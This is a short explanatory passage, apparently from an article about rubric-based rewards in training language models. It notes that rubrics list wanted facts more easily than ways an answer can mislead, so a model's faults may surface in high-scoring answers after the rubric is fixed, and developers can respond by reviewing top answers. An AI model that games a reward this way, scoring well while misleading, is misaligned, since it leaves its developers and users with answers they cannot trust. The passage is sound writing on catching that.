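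Penalties also require the rubric's author to predict mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing the facts an answer should contain is far easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A model changes during training, so the mistakes that matter most may appear only after the author has finished the rubric. Developers can respond by reading the highest-scoring answers during training and adding criteria for the faults they find, which is slower and more expensive than writing the rubric once.
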